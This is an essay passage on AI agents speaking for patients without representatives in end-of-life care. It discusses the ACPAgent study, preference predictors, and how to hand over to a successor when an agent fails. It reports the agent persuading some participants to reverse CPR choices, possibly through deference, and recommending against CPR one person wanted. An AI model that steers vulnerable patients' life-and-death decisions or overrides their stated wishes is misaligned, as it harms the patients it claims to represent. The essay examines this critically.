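Participants told the agent, ACPAgent, what mattered to them in daily life and in medical care, and rated how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. They then worked through five scenarios:

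1. A treatable infection.
2. Incurable cancer, with one to two years to live.
3. Confinement to bed after chemotherapy.
4. A nursing home place, with money tight.
5. Semi-consciousness, with weeks to live and relatives who disagree.

In each round, the participant first chose whether to have cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), an attempt to restart the heart. ACPAgent then showed its recommendation and reasons, and the participant recorded whether they agreed. Those answers went into the instructions for the next round. The researchers did not retrain the underlying model, and its instructions included only the latest round.

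The agent's recommendation matched the participant's first choice in 56 of 75 decisions, or 75%. It contradicted participants in the other 19, and in nine of those they switched to its answer, which raised the agreement to 65 of 75, or 87%. One man, who had never heard of planning care in advance, switched in three consecutive rounds, giving up a refusal of CPR, then a request for it, then another refusal.

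Sim and colleagues suggest that the agent's reasoning helped people reflect, and one participant said that the bot "give me words that describe what I'm feeling". Some of the nine may have reconsidered, but they may also have deferred to a fluent page of text about themselves. The researchers acknowledge that calling the agent personalised may have raised people's trust in it. The study cannot separate these explanations, and until one can, a principal's agreement with her agent is weak evidence that it represents her.

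The researchers also ask when such an agent's role should begin and end, because its authority over families and doctors depends on the answer. An agent that starts too early might contradict a person who can still speak for herself. If it has no end date, an answer she gave at 60 could govern her treatment at 85. One participant wanted a "buddy" that would grow old with her, but she worried about an agent that never stopped learning, and she preferred the stability of a signed document. Others pointed out that new drugs may make a "terminal" illness treatable within a year.

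ACPAgent shows why an agent's shutdown needs planning. The prototype ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI retired from ChatGPT in February 2026, two months before the study appeared at a conference. ACPAgent used the model through OpenAI's service for developers, which OpenAI didn't change at that point, but it isn't clear whether developers can still get the model there. Even if they can, it probably won't be available in 25 years.

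### The dispute over preference predictors

ACPAgent asks people what they want, while a preference predictor infers it, usually after they can no longer answer. Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a predictor that would use surveys to work out what most people of a patient's age, sex and background prefer. Critics objected that this treats the patient as a member of a group and ignores her own reasons. A later proposal, the personalised patient preference predictor, would train a language model on the patient's emails, health records or interviews.

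In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) answer critics of their proposal. Georg Starke and Ralf Jox had argued that language models are inconsistent and might default to the most common view in their original training data. This would most hurt people with unusual wishes, whom personalisation is supposed to help. Starke, Jox and others have since built a predictor of this kind using somewhat different methods. It was right up to 70.6% of the time, about as often as human representatives, who get patients' wishes wrong in roughly a third of cases.

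Earp and colleagues hope for better, and cite a study in which AI simulations of 1,052 people scored "about 85%" on a survey. As they explain elsewhere in the article, that score is relative to how consistently the people answered when they took the same survey twice. If people repeated 80% of their own answers, for example, the simulations would have predicted about 68% of answers correctly. This is still impressive, but no better than Starke's program, and none of the questions was about the person's own medical treatment.

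The deeper objection is that nobody can check a prediction about the patient who needs it. She may have left no record, and she cannot answer now. She may die if doctors withhold treatment, and if she recovers, the illness may have changed her mind. Earp and colleagues accept this but reply that a daughter's guess can't be checked either. They would test predictors on people who can still answer and compare the results with those of human representatives.

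That is a fair way to choose between methods, but it is less useful for someone who has no one else. If a predictor gets a married man's wishes wrong, his wife may notice that the answer doesn't sound like him, but Mrs A has nobody who would notice. She may also have left fewer letters and emails to learn from, and the volunteers in such tests may be less isolated than she is. Earp and colleagues find it hard to imagine a better way to approximate the wishes of people with no suitable representative, though they agree that such patients need extra safeguards.

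In the Harvard Gazette's *It's inoperable cancer. Should AI make call about what happens next?*, Rebecca Weintraub Brendel, who directs Harvard Medical School's Center for Bioethics, is less hopeful. She thinks AI could help with prognosis but doubts that language models can work out what a patient would have wanted. The alternative she describes is not very reassuring either. If a patient always avoided hospitals, the team may guess, knowing it is a guess, that she would not have sought treatment for a fatal illness.

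People also disagree about what the predictor should predict. Earp and colleagues want it to predict the treatment that best fits a person's values, even if she would have refused it. Their example is a patient whose terror of needles would have made her turn down a drip. That seems right in her case, but the approach leaves a lot of room to overrule a patient, and an unrepresented patient has nobody to object that she meant what she said.

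### Whether a poor representative is better than none

One of the six participants with no trusted proxy, a 62-year-old woman, thought an agent would be "better than no decision", and sometimes better than relatives who would want her alive no matter what. She also preferred it to a doctor, because she believed the law required doctors to attempt CPR. She may have been mistaken, since doctors in Singapore have to consider the patient's best interests, according to Sim and colleagues.

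When a patient has no representative, a doctor, a committee or a standing rule usually decides for her. The agent should therefore be compared with whatever the hospital would otherwise do. Adding up the individual choices that Sim and colleagues list gives a rough comparison, if we take each participant's first choice as correct.

| Who or what decides | Matches, out of 75 | Unwanted CPR | Wanted CPR withheld |
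|---|---|---|---|
| A rule of always attempting CPR | 32 | 43 | 0 |
| A rule of attempting it only in the first two scenarios | 53 | 10 | 12 |
| ACPAgent | 56 | 13 | 6 |

Compared with always attempting CPR, the agent avoids 30 unwanted attempts but withholds six that people wanted. The agent is the better choice if withholding a wanted attempt is less than five times as bad as making an unwanted one. I chose the second rule after seeing the answers, which makes it look better than it should. That rule gets almost as many cases right as the agent without using any information about the person, but it makes twice as many of the mistakes that could lead to a death.

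The agent's value also varies with the situation. In the last scenario, it cut unwanted CPR attempts from 12 to 3 and withheld none that people wanted. In the first, it spared one person an unwanted attempt but recommended letting another, who had chosen CPR, die of a treatable infection. He was one of the six with no trusted proxy, so in real life there might have been nobody to object.

These numbers come from 15 people imagining illnesses, so they can only illustrate the choice. Still, the woman of 62 seems to have been partly right. A representative that is wrong a quarter of the time can still be better than a bad default, especially near the end of life, but it is dangerous where the default is good. Her own results are also a warning, because she refused CPR in the scenario where she was confined to bed, then accepted it after the agent recommended it.

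A poor representative can also do harm by ending the search for a better one. If a chatbot answers the hospital staff's questions, they may stop phoning round to find a friend who knows the patient. *The Roboagents Are Coming!* includes a chatbot with no training on the patient's values among the possible models. The hospital's paperwork would then look complete, but the doctors would have learned nothing about the patient from the chatbot.

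Experience with guardians supports this worry. About 1.3 million American adults have one. In *Stripped of Funds, Stripped of Rights*, Diller and Salzman (2021) argue that courts often appoint guardians when a milder measure would do, then fail to supervise them, so that guardianship may sometimes be "a cure worse than the disease". They draw on their own clients' cases, which they acknowledge are not systematic evidence. One clinician quoted by Kaplan said that an acceptable guardian must at least answer the phone and visit once a quarter.

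An agent with a known record of accuracy could reasonably supply evidence to whoever decides for Mrs A., but it should not make the decision itself. Its accuracy is easiest to check while she still has capacity. She could answer twenty scenarios a year without seeing the agent's answers, and somebody independent could compare the two sets. One of the Singapore participants similarly said her confidence would depend on how often, how deeply and how recently she had tested an agent. Twenty answers would give only a rough estimate, though. If the agent matched 15 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy would be about 51% to 91%.

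### How other systems replace a representative

The law provides for human representatives who die, resign or fail. In England, someone who signs a lasting power of attorney can name a replacement attorney in the same document. A court that appoints a deputy to manage a person's affairs can also name a successor and specify the event after which the successor takes over. Many American states have similar rules. These arrangements work only if someone chose the replacement in advance.

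American benefits law also covers the gap between one representative and the next. The Social Security Administration pays some people's benefits to a representative payee, who must spend the money on their needs. If the payee dies or steals the money, the agency normally pays the beneficiary directly while it looks for a replacement. It may withhold the money only if direct payment would cause substantial harm, and then for no more than one month. After that, it must pay the beneficiary even if it hasn't found a new payee, unless the beneficiary is under 15 or legally incompetent, in which case it can wait until it finds one.

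The regulations define substantial harm as a serious physical or mental injury that would outweigh the effect of having no income. This definition expresses the stopping threshold in words, since it weighs the harm of continuing against the harm of cutting the person off. The one-month limit prevents an office from leaving someone without income indefinitely because that is safer for the office. But it would only partly help Mrs A., who would have her money and still not know how to pay the rent with it.

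The agency also lets a beneficiary name up to three people in advance who might serve as payee, and it requires a payee who leaves to pass any savings to the successor or back to the agency.

Britain's energy market offers a model for transferring customers who take no action themselves. When a supplier fails, the regulator Ofgem can appoint a "supplier of last resort" to take over its customers. Their heating stays on without their having to sign or understand anything. The new supplier can reclaim some of its costs through a levy that everybody pays through their bills.

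Moving customers to another provider works best when failures are small. More than two dozen energy suppliers collapsed in 2021 and 2022, and in nearly every case Ofgem moved the firm's customers to another supplier. But Bulb, with more than 1.5 million customers, was too big for that, so the government paid to keep it running under an administrator. Replacing a representative is also harder because, while the gas is the same whoever supplies it, a new representative would know nothing about Mrs A. unless the old one had passed on the information.

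### What an AI agent would need

An agent that speaks for someone should have a successor from the start. Before the provider lets Mrs A.'s agent hold her treatment wishes, she should name a person or office to take over from it, and a second in case the first refuses. Both should have agreed by then. She has no relatives, but she could choose a solicitor or an advocacy charity. I infer this from the rules on attorneys and deputies, as nobody seems to have proposed it for AI agents. The trusted contact that ChatGPT users can name only receives an alert and takes on no authority.

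The successor then needs a record that is usable without the agent. Sim and colleagues propose that such agents state who may change what and log the reasons for major changes, so that human proxies and doctors can question and audit them. Poonsiriwong and colleagues recommend giving companion users their records in an open format. A full list for a medical and financial representative has to cover more than this, and most of the list here is again inference.

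| What the successor receives | Why | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Who may decide what, with copies of any legal documents | The agent's own authority ends with the agent | Ask the solicitor, court or office concerned |
| Her wishes in her own words, with dates and reasons | A bare "yes" may not fit a new illness | Ask her first, then her doctor and anyone who knows her |
| Her answers before and after she saw the agent's suggestion | The agent may have changed her mind | Give more weight to answers she gave unprompted |
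| Open tasks and their deadlines | Nobody else may know about them | Phone the bank, landlord and benefits office |
| Known faults, and the date of the first one | Later entries may be unreliable | Compare with a copy that the agent could not alter |

A person's reasons matter because people say yes to treatment for very different reasons. One participant, a widow with young children, chose CPR in most scenarios so that her children would know somebody had tried. A successor who read only "wants CPR" would still apply it long after the children had grown up. The 62-year-old woman said she would say yes if nobody described the suffering, because she would assume she would return to normal. Without that explanation, her "yes" could lead doctors to do what she most wanted to avoid.

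Someone also has to be available to use the record. Several participants in Sim and colleagues' study wanted a human to sign off the agent's decisions, and Earp and colleagues want human representatives and doctors to stay responsible. Neither paper estimates how many people this would take. Sim and colleagues point out that the ageing societies that most want such agents are running short of people to supervise them.

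A Maryland working group estimated that about four full-time public surrogates could cover the whole state, where hospitals file at least 200 guardianship petitions a year over medical treatment, or about 50 per surrogate. The group rejected the idea mainly because it wanted several points of view on each decision, but also because the state was short of money. It noted that volunteer boards have trouble filling their seats too. If a provider with 10,000 dependent users closed, and 1% of them were in hospital without decision-making capacity that week, the 100 cases would occupy all four surrogates for about six months at that rate. Naming a fallback representative in the terms of service therefore achieves little unless someone has checked that there are enough staff to take the cases.

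Money set aside in advance would pay for handovers. No one appears to have proposed a handover fund for AI agents, whether a trust set up by the provider or a levy like the one in the energy market. If each handover cost £300 and 2% of dependent users lost their provider in a year, an annual levy of £6 per dependent user would cover the handovers. A levy would pay for them even when the failed firm had saved nothing, but careful providers would subsidise careless ones, and one very large failure could empty the fund.

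### When the record itself is wrong

A good handover can also pass on errors in the old agent's records. In the invented example used earlier to set a stopping threshold, one agent in a hundred was harmful, but among the agents flagged by a monitoring program, about 15 in a hundred were. Successors who take over after a safety stop will therefore receive much less reliable records than average. A provider that tests the accuracy of its records across all users will overestimate how reliable those successors' records are.

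Some errors will be hard to see because Mrs A. appears to have approved them. Suppose she refused CPR, then agreed to it after her agent recommended it. ACPAgent would have used that agreement in the next round, so one moment of deference could shape later recommendations. If the successor is another AI agent that learns from the same record, it will probably reach the same conclusion, and a doctor might mistake this for an independent second opinion.

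A wrong record can badly harm a hospital patient who has no visitors. In a teaching case in the AMA Journal of Ethics, an unidentified 82-year-old man arrives at a hospital with pneumonia. A doctor overhears a nurse saying that another patient's family has decided against resuscitation, and assumes she means him. When his heart stops, the team does nothing for five minutes before reviving him, and his doctor believes the delay has injured his brain. Ryan Chiu, commenting on the case, observes that nobody is there to demand an explanation. A relative at the bedside might have caught the mistake quickly.

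Whoever takes over from Mrs A.'s agent should treat entries made after the first sign of a fault as unconfirmed, and check earlier ones against what she says now, her doctor's notes and what people who have known her say. If the ward cannot wait for those checks, wrongly withholding treatment would be worse than wrongly giving it. An unconfirmed note that she would accept an operation could support treatment that the doctors already think is best for her, but one that she would rather die should not, by itself, stop them from treating an infection they can cure.
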